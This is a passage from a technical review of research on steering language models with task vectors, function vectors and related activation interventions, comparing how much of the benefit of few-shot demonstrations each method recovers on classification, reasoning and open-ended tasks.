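| LLaMA 7B | 70.8 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4 | 62.6 | 69.2 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 |

One vector does about as well as several on knowledge tasks, but not on categorization. In LLaMA 7B, the task vector barely beats chance on categorization, which is 50 percent. It recovers 23 percent of the few-shot gain over that baseline in LLaMA 7B, 42 percent in Llama 3 8B and 44 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The label vectors, one for each demonstration, recover 58, 66 and 68 percent, so about a third or more of the gain is still missing.

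The comparison is somewhat uneven because the prompt that receives the label vectors already contains the labels 0 and 1 and the task format, while the prompt that receives the task vector contains only a query. Zheng and colleagues count any answer other than 0 or 1 as wrong, and they report that when the task vector failed, the model often favored some other token. Part of the difference may therefore come from the first prompt showing which answers are allowed. Todd and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind with function vectors, which worked much better in prompts with shuffled outputs than on bare queries. Injecting the task vector into the prompt with random labels would make the comparison fairer.

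### Do the label vectors merge?

Zheng and colleagues also erased the label tokens' hidden states in ordinary few-shot runs, replacing them with zeros or random values. On the capitals task, accuracy held up until they had erased every label. On string length, it fell gradually as they erased more. We would expect this if one remaining demonstration is enough to identify "capital of", while every labeled string helps locate the cutoff. The result is evidence that each demonstration matters more for string length than for capitals, whether or not the label vectors ever merge.

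The evidence for merging comes mainly from comparing the layers where each transfer works. On the capitals task in LLaMA 7B, label vectors worked best at layers 6 to 10, and the task vector worked best at layers 12 to 15. This order is consistent with information moving from the labels to the last separator. On string length, Zheng and colleagues found no such shift, and the task vector stayed near chance at every layer.

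Another experiment fits the theory less well. The researchers averaged the label vectors within each prompt and put the same average at every label position. Accuracy dropped, which they took as evidence that the vectors hold different information. But the drop was largest on knowledge tasks, where, according to the theory, the vectors become alike. In LLaMA 7B, accuracy fell to zero on all five knowledge tasks but stayed at 66 percent on strings of "a" and "b", the same as with separate vectors. One possible reason is that the state at a label also encodes the label itself. An average of the states for "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa" may not resemble the state for any word, whereas a categorization task has only two labels to average.

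Zheng and colleagues also found that the label vectors clearly encode the length of the string in early layers. Deleting ten dimensions to remove that information sharply lowers accuracy in those layers, but does little harm from about layer 13. They conclude that by then the model has turned the raw length into a more abstract form of the rule. Another possible explanation is that later layers no longer depend on the label tokens, since transferring these vectors works best before layer 11.

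The contrast between the two kinds of task doesn't hold in every model. In Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA 7B trained for conversation, a task vector averaged over many runs scored 80 percent on comparing pairs of numbers. Few-shot prompting scored 57 percent with eight demonstrations and 58 percent with 16, and the label vectors did no better. The averaged vector also beat few-shot prompting on digits, 78 percent to 71. In Vicuna 13B, few-shot accuracy on the categorization tests ranged from 31 to 53 percent, so there was little or nothing for a vector to recover. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently and that they don't know why.

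The Vicuna 7B result suggests that one vector can sometimes express a categorization rule, even when a single prompt conveys that rule poorly. Every run of a task used the same rule, so averaging could combine evidence from far more demonstrations than one prompt contains. In LLaMA 7B, however, the same averaging left accuracy on pairs of numbers at 49 percent. Learned task vectors, like those of Yang, Cho and colleagues, would help show whether one vector can express the rules for string length or letter case in LLaMA 7B.

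## Does one vector carry multi-step procedures and reasoning?

When a task takes several steps, one vector usually recovers little of what the demonstrations add, though there is a clear exception. Xiong and colleagues gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models eight demonstrations of each task and compared five ways of reusing them: task vectors, function vectors, in-context vectors, conceptors and their own method, the task operator. Task vectors recovered 46 to 93 percent of the gain on translation and plurals. Five other tasks are harder:

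- Reverse: write 5 to 12 letters in the opposite order, so that "d b f g d e" becomes "e d g f b d".
- Deduplicate: keep only the first occurrence of each letter, so that "g e h d h h" becomes "g e h d".
- GSM8K: solve a school arithmetic problem, such as what a farmer earns from 16 eggs a day if she uses 7 and sells the rest at $2 each.
- MATH500: solve a competition problem, such as converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates.
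- GPQA-Diamond: answer a multiple-choice science question, such as which energy difference would let a physicist tell two short-lived quantum states apart.

In the last three, the demonstrations contain worked solutions. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, ends with "Let's think step by step", so the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers.

| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Task vector share | Function vector share |
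|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 43.8 | 4% | 0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 67.2 | 14% | 31% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 21.9 | 4% | 7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 48.4 | 13% | 13% |
| Deduplicate | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 24.2 | 0% | 68% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 76.6 | 12% | 74% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 33.6 | 7% | 7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 37.5 | 6% | 6% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 89.4 | 44% | −9% |
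| | Qwen3-8B | 58.8 | 90.8 | 47% | 15% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 70.0 | 8% | 38% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9 | 80.1 | 8% | 9% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 23.6 | 55.8 | 14% | 7% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 19.0 | 61.2 | 17% | 8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 17.7 | 37.9 | 17% | −13% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 34.8 | 11% | −11% |

The table omits the Llama models on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond because demonstrations helped them little or not at all there. The other two older methods do no better overall. In-context vectors recovered nothing on Reverse and Deduplicate and at most 4 percent on GSM8K. Conceptors recovered at most 15 percent on the two letter tasks and 37 percent on GSM8K.

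The exception is the function vector on Deduplicate, which recovers about 70 percent of the gain in both Qwen models. Over ten random sets of demonstrations, Qwen3-8B averaged 56 percent accuracy with the function vector and 7 percent with the task vector, so the result isn't due to one lucky set. Copying the input would almost always fail, because only about 4 percent of random strings contain no repeated letter if all lengths from 5 to 12 are equally common. So one vector can sometimes convey a procedure that the model has to apply letter by letter.

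It is less clear why the task vector fails on Deduplicate in the same model. A hidden state copied at layer L may fall short because it contains only what attention heads wrote up to that layer, whereas a function vector can take the outputs of later heads and insert them earlier. That wouldn't explain why function vectors fail in the Llama models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that vectors taken from the colon before the answer capture only a limited part of a task, especially when it combines independent subtasks. But Reverse, like Deduplicate, applies a single rule throughout, and no single vector recovers even a third of the gain on Reverse.

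### What demonstrations do to an attention head

The task operator starts from the identity u = w u′ + b, which follows from how attention weights work. Suppose a head gives token i the score s_i and reads the vector v_i from it. The token's weight is exp(s_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s_i) over all tokens, and the head's output is

u = Σ_i (exp(s_i) / Z) v_i

Let Z′ be the same sum over only the tokens outside the demonstrations. If we mask the demonstrations, the remaining weights become exp(s_i) / Z′, and the output is u′. Putting the demonstrations back multiplies each of these weights by w = Z′ / Z and adds the demonstrations' contribution, b, to the output, so u = w u′ + b.

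In a simplified example, one head at the last arrow in "hot → cold, up → down, big →" attends to only four tokens, and the vectors have two numbers instead of the usual hundred or so.

| Token | exp(s) | Vector read |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 4 | (0, 5) |
| down | 2 | (5, 5) |
| big | 3 | (4, 0) |
| last arrow | 1 | (0, 4) |

Here Z is 10 and Z′ is 4, so w is 0.4. The rest of the calculation is

u′ = 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 1)

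b = 0.4 × (0, 5) + 0.2 × (5, 5) = (1, 3)

u = 0.4 × (3, 1) + (1, 3) = (2.2, 3.4)

The demonstrations thus scale what the head reads from the query down to 40 percent and add a contribution of their own.

Both effects can vary with the query. If exp(s) for the query word were 13 instead of 3, w would rise to 14/20, or 0.7, and b would halve to (0.5, 1.5). In practice, they mostly vary little. Xiong and colleagues measured w and b for each head at each token position and layer, using 32 queries per task. On average across four models and three tasks, w had a standard deviation below a tenth of its mean in 81 percent of cases, and the b vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in 92 percent. The direction of b was least stable on GSM8K.

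Even if w and b are constant, the change that demonstrations make to the head's output is not. Rearranging the identity gives

u − u′ = b − (1 − w) u′

For "big", this change is (−0.8, 2.4). If we replace "big" with a word from which the head reads (0, 4) and keep every score the same, then u′ is (0, 4), u is (1, 4.6), and the change is (1, 0.6). No fixed vector can produce both changes, but the same w and b give the right output for both words.

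### Replaying both effects

The task operator stores w and b and applies them in a run without demonstrations:

1. Run the model on the eight demonstrations followed by each of 32 unlabeled queries, and record w and b at every head, layer and token position from the query onwards.
2. Average them over the queries. Each template token, such as "Input" or "Output", keeps its own values. The tokens of the query's content share one average for each head, and the tokens that the model generates share another.
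3. In the zero-shot run, replace each head's output u₀ with w u₀ + b, and continue doing so as the model writes its answer.

The stored values are the same for every query, but their effect depends on the query because w multiplies the head's current output. The operator also acts at thousands of points, so it is far from being one vector. These are its recovered shares:

| Model | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
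|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 71% | 79% | 86% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 86% | 62% | 75% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 143% | 72% | 81% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 106% | 75% | 90% | – | – |

The operator recovers more than the task vector and the function vector in every case, although on Deduplicate in Qwen3-4B it beats the function vector by only one correct answer out of 128. Shares above 100 percent mean the model did better than it did with the demonstrations. On Reverse with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over 32 queries instead of 8 lowered accuracy from 56 to 52 percent, closer to the few-shot level of 48 percent.

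The operator's effect comes from a minority of the layers and token positions it adjusts, but from more than one. Xiong and colleagues ranked every combination of layer and token position by how much the operator relied on it. Keeping only the top 1 percent gave almost no correct answers for nearly every combination of model and letter task. On Reverse and Uppercase, the task of capitalizing a row of letters, keeping the top 20 percent worked nearly as well as keeping everything. On Deduplicate, pruning helped, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 66 to 83 percent, so some of the adjustments must have been interfering with the task.

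They also switched off whole types of position in Qwen3-4B. In this accuracy table, "content" means the query's input tokens and "output" means the tokens the model generates.

| Positions adjusted | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, content and output | 100.0 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 86.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Template and output | 100.0 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 85.4 | 53.6 | 29.3 |
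| Template and content | 100.0 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| Template only | 100.0 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 79.6 | 47.2 | 22.2 |

Template tokens are enough for Uppercase, as they are for translation and plurals. Reverse depends most on the content tokens. Removing their adjustments lowers accuracy from 39 to 9 percent, though removing the output adjustments also eliminates more than half of the correct answers. Deduplicate depends most on the output tokens, which makes sense because the model has to check at each step which letters it has already written.

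These results suggest why a task vector does badly on Reverse. The vector changes one template token, and the model still computes the letters' hidden states as if there had been no demonstrations. In a few-shot run, the demonstrations can change how the model processes each letter before it starts to answer.

However, the ablations only show which positions this operator needs. On Deduplicate with Qwen3-4B, the function vector scored 16.4 percent, nearly as much as the full operator and more than the operator restricted to template tokens. The model can therefore perform Deduplicate about as well with a single vector, even though the operator relies on adjustments at many output tokens.

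### Why adding alone scores zero

Xiong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the operator separately in Qwen3-4B, at the template tokens. To test addition alone, they fixed w at 1 and set b to the average change, u − u′, at each head in every layer. To test scaling alone, they fixed b at 0 and refitted w.

| Version | Uppercase | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and add | 100.0 | 79.6 | 47.2 | 22.2 |
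| Scale only | 0.0 | 79.8 | 31.4 | 17.7 |
| Add only | 0.0 | 34.9 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

Both partial versions also scored 0 on translation, plurals, Reverse and Deduplicate. The result for adding alone is puzzling because a function vector is also purely additive, and the same model scored 94.5 percent on Uppercase with one.

This is probably because small errors build up. The average change is slightly wrong for any given query, as the two example words showed, and the add-only version makes this error at every head in every layer. Each layer therefore receives hidden states that the layers below have already distorted. A function vector makes only one change, at one layer, and leaves the model's normal computation intact elsewhere.

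Scaling also limits how errors spread. If an earlier mistake shifts u′ by an amount e, the full operator passes on only w × e, or 40 percent of the error in the worked example, while the add-only version passes on all of it. This may explain why adding at every layer lowered GSM8K accuracy from 74.5 percent to 34.9, well below the accuracy with no intervention. It remains a hypothesis because the experiment didn't refit the added vectors layer by layer or apply them at a single layer.

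The ablation therefore shows that this way of replacing the full operation with a fixed addition fails when applied throughout the model, not that additive vectors are too weak to carry a task. Scaling alone sometimes helps. On GSM8K, it did as well as both parts together at these positions, recovering 36 percent of the few-shot gain without adding anything read from the demonstrations.

### Do demonstrations supply a method or an answer format?

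On the reasoning benchmarks, much of the gain from demonstrations probably comes from the form of the answer. Xiong and colleagues accepted only answers that followed the phrase "The answer is" and stopped the model after 512 tokens. The demonstrations also show a short style of solution, so a zero-shot run could reason correctly but reach the limit before giving its answer.

The zero-shot scores also suggest that many of the Qwen models' runs never gave an answer that the scoring could read. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 percent, but the Qwen models score only 17.7 and 21.2 percent. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 39.3 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 87.4 percent on MATH500 when it answers without an extended thinking phase but may write up to 32,768 tokens. The zero-shot score of 19 percent on MATH500 therefore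 can't be a fair measure of the model's ability.

GSM8K shows the same discrepancy for Llama-3.1-8B. *CoT Vectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.4 percent accuracy on 1,000 of the test problems with only an instruction to think step by step. Xiong and colleagues measured 37.9 percent zero-shot and 80.1 percent few-shot. Against the higher baseline, demonstrations would add about 3 points instead of 42, and the task vector's score of 41.3 percent would be far below zero-shot accuracy. Most of what the vector failed to recover may therefore have been the ability to finish in the expected form.

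Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on instruction-trained models in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Common scoring software for GSM8K takes the last number in the output as the answer, but the zero-shot prompt asks the model to put its answer in a box. When they changed the software to read the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above few-shot accuracy. Under the original scoring, demonstrations still raised accuracy when they blanked out everything except the closing phrase "So the answer is". When they blanked out that phrase too, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level.

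Under corrected scoring, demonstrations gave the stronger models little or no benefit on GSM8K and MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes. Even demonstrations with solutions written by much stronger models rarely helped. But weaker and older models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama 2 7B, improved substantially. Cheng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations give these models intermediate steps they struggle to produce alone.

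Demonstrations can change how a model works through a problem without making it more accurate overall. Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without eight demonstrations, but only about half of the errors were on the same problems.

Transfer between benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues built a task operator from GSM8K and applied it to MATH500. Qwen3-4B scored 51.2 percent, the same as with an operator built from MATH problems, and they take this as evidence of a reusable reasoning component. On GPQA-Diamond, the GSM8K operator raised accuracy from 17.7 to only 21.7 percent, while an operator built from GPQA questions raised it to 33.3 percent. GSM8K and MATH500 answers both end with a number or expression after "The answer is", whereas GPQA answers end with a letter in brackets. Transfer of the answer format could therefore explain these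 results about as well as transfer of a reasoning method.

An older paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), found something similar with ordinary demonstrations. Worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense test helped considerably on multiple-choice arithmetic, but much less on arithmetic with a different answer format. Examples from the right task worked better still in both cases, so format was only part of what the demonstrations supplied.

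### Vectors made from worked solutions

A vector built directly from worked solutions, instead of from a few-shot prompt, could also carry reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues ran the model on problems with and without worked solutions and averaged the difference in the answer tokens' hidden states, usually over 3,000 examples. They then added the resulting vector at one layer while the model solved new problems.

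The extracted vector raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B across four sets of problems. The true gains may be smaller, since each layer was evaluated separately and these scores come from the best one. On average across all layers, the vector lowered accuracy.

Results were worst at the middle layers, where task vectors usually work best. On GSM8K, the Qwen model's accuracy was 74.6 percent without a vector, 78.2 percent with one at layer 6 and 66.3 percent with one at layer 14. The drop seems to come from the vector itself rather than the layer where it is injected, because the layer 6 vector gave 75.3 percent when injected at layer 14, while the layer 14 vector gave 63.8 percent at layer 6. Li, Wang and colleagues found that hidden states in the middle layers vary in many directions from problem to problem, so an average over problems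 may retain little that is useful for a new one.

Training the vectors by gradient descent raised the gains to about 4.0 points on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights, gained about 1.5 points on Qwen and 1.3 on Llama, so the trained vector was clearly better on Qwen and about equal on Llama. The baseline is ordinary zero-shot reasoning in a readable format, so these small gains are a better guide to what a vector adds to reasoning than the larger GSM8K gains in the few-shot comparison.

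Much larger gains appear in models that haven't learned to follow instructions. In *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vector in a large model and a matrix that converts that vector for use in a smaller model. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 45.0 to 66.9 percent on GSM8K and from 38.1 to 59.1 percent on MATH. The instruction-trained version stayed at about 86 percent on GSM8K and 76 percent on MATH.

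Some of the base model's improvement comes from repairing broken output. On a problem about eraser and pencil prices, the model without the vector repeated a meaningless token 502 times until it reached the length limit. With the vector, it wrote a complete and correct solution. On another problem, it set up the right equation with and without the vector but solved it correctly only with the vector. Qi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how much of the gain comes from repairing broken output and how much from solving problems more accurately.

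The controls also don't show whether the vector transfers reasoning from the larger model. On MATH, a random vector with its own trained matrix gave 42.6 percent, and a vector trained directly in the small model gave 37.5 percent. A suitable matrix can turn any nonzero vector into any other, so all three methods could in principle have produced the same vector. The scores must therefore differ because of how training proceeded rather than because of a limit on what one vector can express.

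A vector can also improve reasoning by changing how the solution begins. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training one vector at one layer often recovers much of the improvement from training the whole model to reason. At the last layer, the vector mainly makes opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the answer with these words, without the vector, gave about three quarters of that vector's gain.

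Other vectors affect specific habits of reasoning, such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding such a vector made two reasoning models backtrack more often, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. But in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector that made a reasoning model backtrack never did so in the base model that the reasoning model was trained from. Whether a vector starts a procedure can therefore depend on what the model's later layers have learned to do with it.

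## Does one vector work when the answer is long or open-ended?

A single vector can sometimes set the language or attitude of a longer answer, but it often fails when the answer must follow a structure that only the demonstrations show. A one-word answer is nearly complete once the model gets the first token right. In a longer answer, each new token also depends on the words already written, so the vector's effect can be strong at the start and fade later.

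### Thousands of everyday tasks

In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks, compared with the 18 used by Hendel and colleagues. Their dataset, QuiteAFew, comes from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers from an OpenAI model. They kept only instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs and have checkable answers. For example, they excluded naming the largest city on a continent because there are too few continents. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 examples for each remaining instruction.

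For each task, the researchers drew eight examples at random, put seven in the few-shot prompt and used the eighth as the query. They repeated this ten times. They used Llama-3-8B and extracted and injected the task vector at the arrow in the usual way. They then gave a judge model the instruction, a reference answer and the output, and it scored the output's format and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10.

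The vector did better than the zero-shot run but worse than the demonstrations. Even at layer 15 of 32, where it worked best, its average correctness was below 3 out of 10. The first version of the paper plots the scores without giving the averages for the three conditions, so we can't compute what share of the demonstrations' gain over zero-shot the vector recovered.

Correctness rose clearly around layer 15 for instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze". For "edit" and "describe" instructions, it was about the same at every layer, including the first and last, where task vectors normally do little. So the vector probably didn't help much with those tasks.

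Format marks with the vector were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified the task as a choice among categories without identifying what each category meant. However, the marking scheme would produce a gap anyway. Correct answers nearly always have the right format, but a wrong answer also gets a high format mark if it is a label on a classification task or a "yes" or "no" on a yes-or-no question. It would be more informative to know whether the gap is wider with the vector than with demonstrations.

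Translation into French is one of the successes. The input was a sentence about a novel that explores human relationships in a dystopian future. Without a vector, the model wrote another English sentence on the same theme. With the vector, it wrote "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique". The few-shot answer was identical except that it began with "Le roman" ("the novel") instead of "Ce livre" ("this book").

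Labeling parts of speech is one task where the vector fails. Given few-shot examples, the model labeled the whole sentence "We love to travel in the summer", beginning "We (pronoun) love (verb)". With the vector, it only repeated the sentence, as it did with neither the vector nor the examples.

Both answers are a full sentence long, but the first word matters much more in the translation, because once the model has written a French word, more French becomes likely. In the labeling task, the answer starts with "We" whether the model is labeling or copying, so a correct first token doesn't make labeling more likely. The model needs the task information one token later, when it has to write an opening bracket instead of "love". This may be why the vector fails on the labeling task, although two examples can't establish it.

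### A separate vector for each step

Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures. The arrow's hidden state could contain the whole task, mixed with other information that interferes, or part of the task could be somewhere else in the few-shot run. To investigate, they made up a task with distinct parts. The model receives a description of a car, including its color, model, year, engine, location, mileage and price, and has to extract three of these facts as a JSON object, a standard format for structured data:

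{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

Only the demonstrations show which facts to extract, what to call them and in which order to put them.

The researchers compared three conditions on 100 pairs of few-shot prompts and new descriptions. In the first, they injected no vector, and in the second, they injected the usual task vector at the arrow. In the third, they used what they call sub-task vectors, overwriting the layer-15 hidden state at each step of the answer with the state from the matching place in the last demonstration's answer. To predict the car's color, for example, they replaced the hidden state of the colon after "color" with that of the matching colon in the demonstration.

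The table gives the average probability of the right next token, apparently with the correct answer up to that point already in the text.

| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| the name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| the name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
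| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference to any of the six probabilities. The city and the model are fairly likely even without a vector, because the field's name and part of the object come before them. The field names themselves are nearly impossible to guess without demonstrations.

The arrow's state at layer 15 therefore doesn't seem to contain the field names in a form that later steps can use. In one example, Tikhonov and colleagues tried every state from the demonstration's answer at every step. The model recovered each field name only with the state of the token directly before it, such as the opening bracket and quotation mark before "color". The model seems to form each part of the task shortly before it needs it. In an ordinary few-shot run, it doesn't need to store the full plan at the arrow, since each new token can attend to the demonstrations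 again.

The results for the field names are weaker evidence than they look. Every demonstration uses the same names, so the state just before "color" may simply contain the next word. Ordinary task vector experiments prevent this leak with a dummy query, but that doesn't work when every answer contains the same word.

The car's color is a better test because it changes from one description to the next. In the example, the demonstration's car was green and the new car was gray, so copying the demonstration's answer would have given the wrong color. The inserted state must have helped the model get the color from the new description.

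The example rules out the simplest version of the objection that the state only conveyed local format, such as the fact that a value follows a colon. The state of any of the three field names could produce the punctuation that follows a name, as we would expect of local format. But only the colon after "color" led to the right color, while the colons after "city" and "model" failed.

The word "color" just before the colon can't explain the result by itself either, because the run without a vector has the same word in the same place, and the right color has a probability of only 0.02. However, the demonstrations also show that a color should be written as a single lower-case word. Without them, the model might have written "Gray" or a longer phrase, and a vector that conveyed only the format would then raise the probability of "gray". Accepting any spelling of the right color in the run without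 a vector would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

The test also used only extracted vectors, in one model and at one layer. A single vector trained by gradient descent might still convey all three fields.

### Tone and safety

Demonstrations can also show a style to keep throughout the answer, such as politeness. Sheng Liu and colleagues tested their in-context vectors on this kind of behavior in 2023. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent test of these vectors against function vectors.

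The researchers tested detoxification, where the model must rewrite an offensive sentence without the insults, and sentiment transfer, where it must turn a one-star review into a positive one. The prompts contained no instruction, and classifiers judged whether each output was safe or positive. The researchers also measured variety in wording by the share of distinct words.

| Task | Measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
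|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification | Safe outputs | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| | Distinct words | 83.2% | 82.1% | 47.4% |
| Sentiment transfer | Positive outputs | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| | Distinct words | 97.2% | 96.9% | 75.8% |

The sentiment results are from Llama 2 Chat 7B. The detoxification results are labeled Llama 2 7B in the table but Pythia 6.9B in its caption. There are no few-shot scores, so we can measure the gain over zero-shot runs but not the share of few-shot behavior the vector recovers.

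In-context vectors had a large effect on both behaviors, but they also made the text much more repetitive. Given one offensive sentence, the model mostly repeated "A:". Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs before scoring and kept a vector in the comparison if at least 60 percent of its outputs remained. The scores of 96.2 and 86.5 percent may therefore leave out many failures. A safety classifier can also rate text as safe when it has lost the meaning of the original sentence. Some outputs worked well, such as one that turned a complaint about a car rental company into praise for its great deals and friendly staff.

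These results come from vectors built with a question-and-answer format. Liu and colleagues' original format produced more fluent text but a somewhat weaker effect. On sentiment transfer, the effect also depended heavily on which demonstrations the researchers used to build the vector. They tuned the strength of the in-context vectors for each task but did not tune the function vectors' strength, which gave the in-context vectors an advantage.

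Adding a function vector made the desired behavior less common than adding no vector, although the detoxification score varied widely between runs. Function vectors depend on a small set of attention heads with a large effect on the task, and Brumley and colleagues found no such set for these two behaviors. Moving the function vector from a third of the way through the model to a middle layer raised its average score on the two tasks by about 10 percent, and adding it at two middle layers raised the score by up to 21 percent.

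The in-context vector's effect weakened when Brumley and colleagues added it to fewer layers.

On word tasks, function vectors did better than in-context vectors, which recovered almost nothing in tests by Xiong and colleagues. The format of the demonstrations also matters. On capitalization, Brumley and colleagues measured 29 percent accuracy without a vector and 26 percent with an in-context vector in the original format. When they contrasted correct answers with random words instead, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 97 percent for the function vector.

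### Short-sighted and long-term choices

Yang, Cho and colleagues tested a single learned task vector on free-text answers to questions about choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as one movie now or two after a week. In the training data, the answer is always to take the immediate reward. The researchers trained the vector to make such answers more likely and injected it at the last token of the question, at the model's middle layer.

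ChatGPT-5 then rated the model's answers, giving 10 to the short-sighted choice and 0 to the far-sighted choice or an irrelevant answer. A high rating therefore means that the model adopted the demonstrated preference, not that it made a good choice. On each of five Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answers with the learned vector had a higher average rating than answers with demonstrations, a task vector or a function vector.

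Although the answers are free text, the model only has to decide which of the question's options to choose. Once it has written "Watch a movie", it can copy the rest from the question. The result is good evidence that one vector can convey a preference, but weak evidence that it can guide a long answer.

The comparison with few-shot prompting is again unequal, since the vector uses a training set of 500 questions and the prompt contains eight demonstrations. Irrelevant answers score 0, so part of the vector's lead could also come from keeping the model on topic.

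### Injecting once or at every token

A vector injected once, before the answer begins, can affect later tokens in two ways. It influences the first words, which then become part of the text the model continues. Later tokens can also attend to the altered hidden state in the layers above the injection.

The second route can work well for short answers, though not equally well in every model. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained vectors for the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last. Averaged over their seven short-answer tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 79 percent with these vectors, compared with 83 percent when the vector was at the last token. Neither kind of extracted vector scored more than 2 percent at the fourth token. In Qwen2.5-32B, the learned vector scored 76 percent at the last token but only 36 percent at the fourth.

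Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared single and repeated injection on longer answers from Mistral 7B. They tried to control the language, safety and formality of the answers. For each property, they built 30 pairs of prompts, with demonstrations that show the property in one prompt and its opposite in the other. They then averaged the outputs of the attention heads over the prompts of each kind and subtracted:

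Δ_i = average with the property at step i − average with its opposite at step i

In a run without demonstrations, they added α Δ_i to the attention heads' outputs in every layer, where α sets the strength. They did this in three ways:

- at the first step only;
- at every step with the same strength;
- at every step with a strength that falls steadily to zero.

Injecting the vector only at the first step almost never changed the language of the answer. In one example, the researchers asked in English for two types of desert biome and tried to get an answer in Italian. The model began with "Due", which is Italian for "two", but continued as if it were the English word, with "to the arid climate". Injecting at every step gave a proper Italian answer. At four times the strength, it gave nonsense made of Italian words.

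A single injection did better at making answers safe or formal, but the model's answers usually have these properties anyway.

The falling strength kept most of the effect with less disruption. Scalena and colleagues measured disruption by how much the vectors raised the perplexity of the text that the model wrote with demonstrations. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model.

| Injection, desert example | Strength α | Rise in perplexity |
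|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1 | 26.75 |
| Every step | 1 | 2.57 |
| Every step | 4 | 5.09 |
| Every step, falling to zero | 1 at the start | 2.33 |

The fluent English answer scores much worse than the Italian nonsense, so the measure reflects how close the model is to its few-shot behavior more than how fluent its text is.

The French translation from Tikhonov and colleagues shows that one injection can sometimes be enough to change the language. Its opening, "Ce livre", is clearly French, whereas "Due" is also an English word, so the model could easily return to English after it. The methods also differ. A task vector overwrites one hidden state, while Scalena and colleagues changed the output of every attention head. They used a different Δ_i at each step, so their success with repeated injection doesn't show that one constant vector would be enough.

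### Why a constant vector suits a lasting tendency

A fixed vector added to the final hidden state shifts each word's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the text, as with the labels in text classification. Adding it at every token therefore multiplies the odds of one word over another by the same factor throughout the answer. A factor of 50 in favor of a French word over its English counterpart helps wherever the model has to choose between the two. In the car task, a factor of 50 in favor of "color" over "city" would help with the first field name and hurt with the second.

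A vector injected at a middle layer is more flexible, because later layers can combine it with what the model has already written. This may be how one function vector can make the Qwen models remove repeated letters. But the model has to determine the next step from its own output, which isn't necessary when the same tendency applies throughout the answer.

Even for a lasting tendency, a constant injection can be too strong, because it also affects tokens that don't need it. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) reports that injecting a vector at constant strength makes text repetitive and that reducing the strength over time helps. Scalena and colleagues propose adjusting the strength at each step according to how much the vector would change the next-token probabilities.

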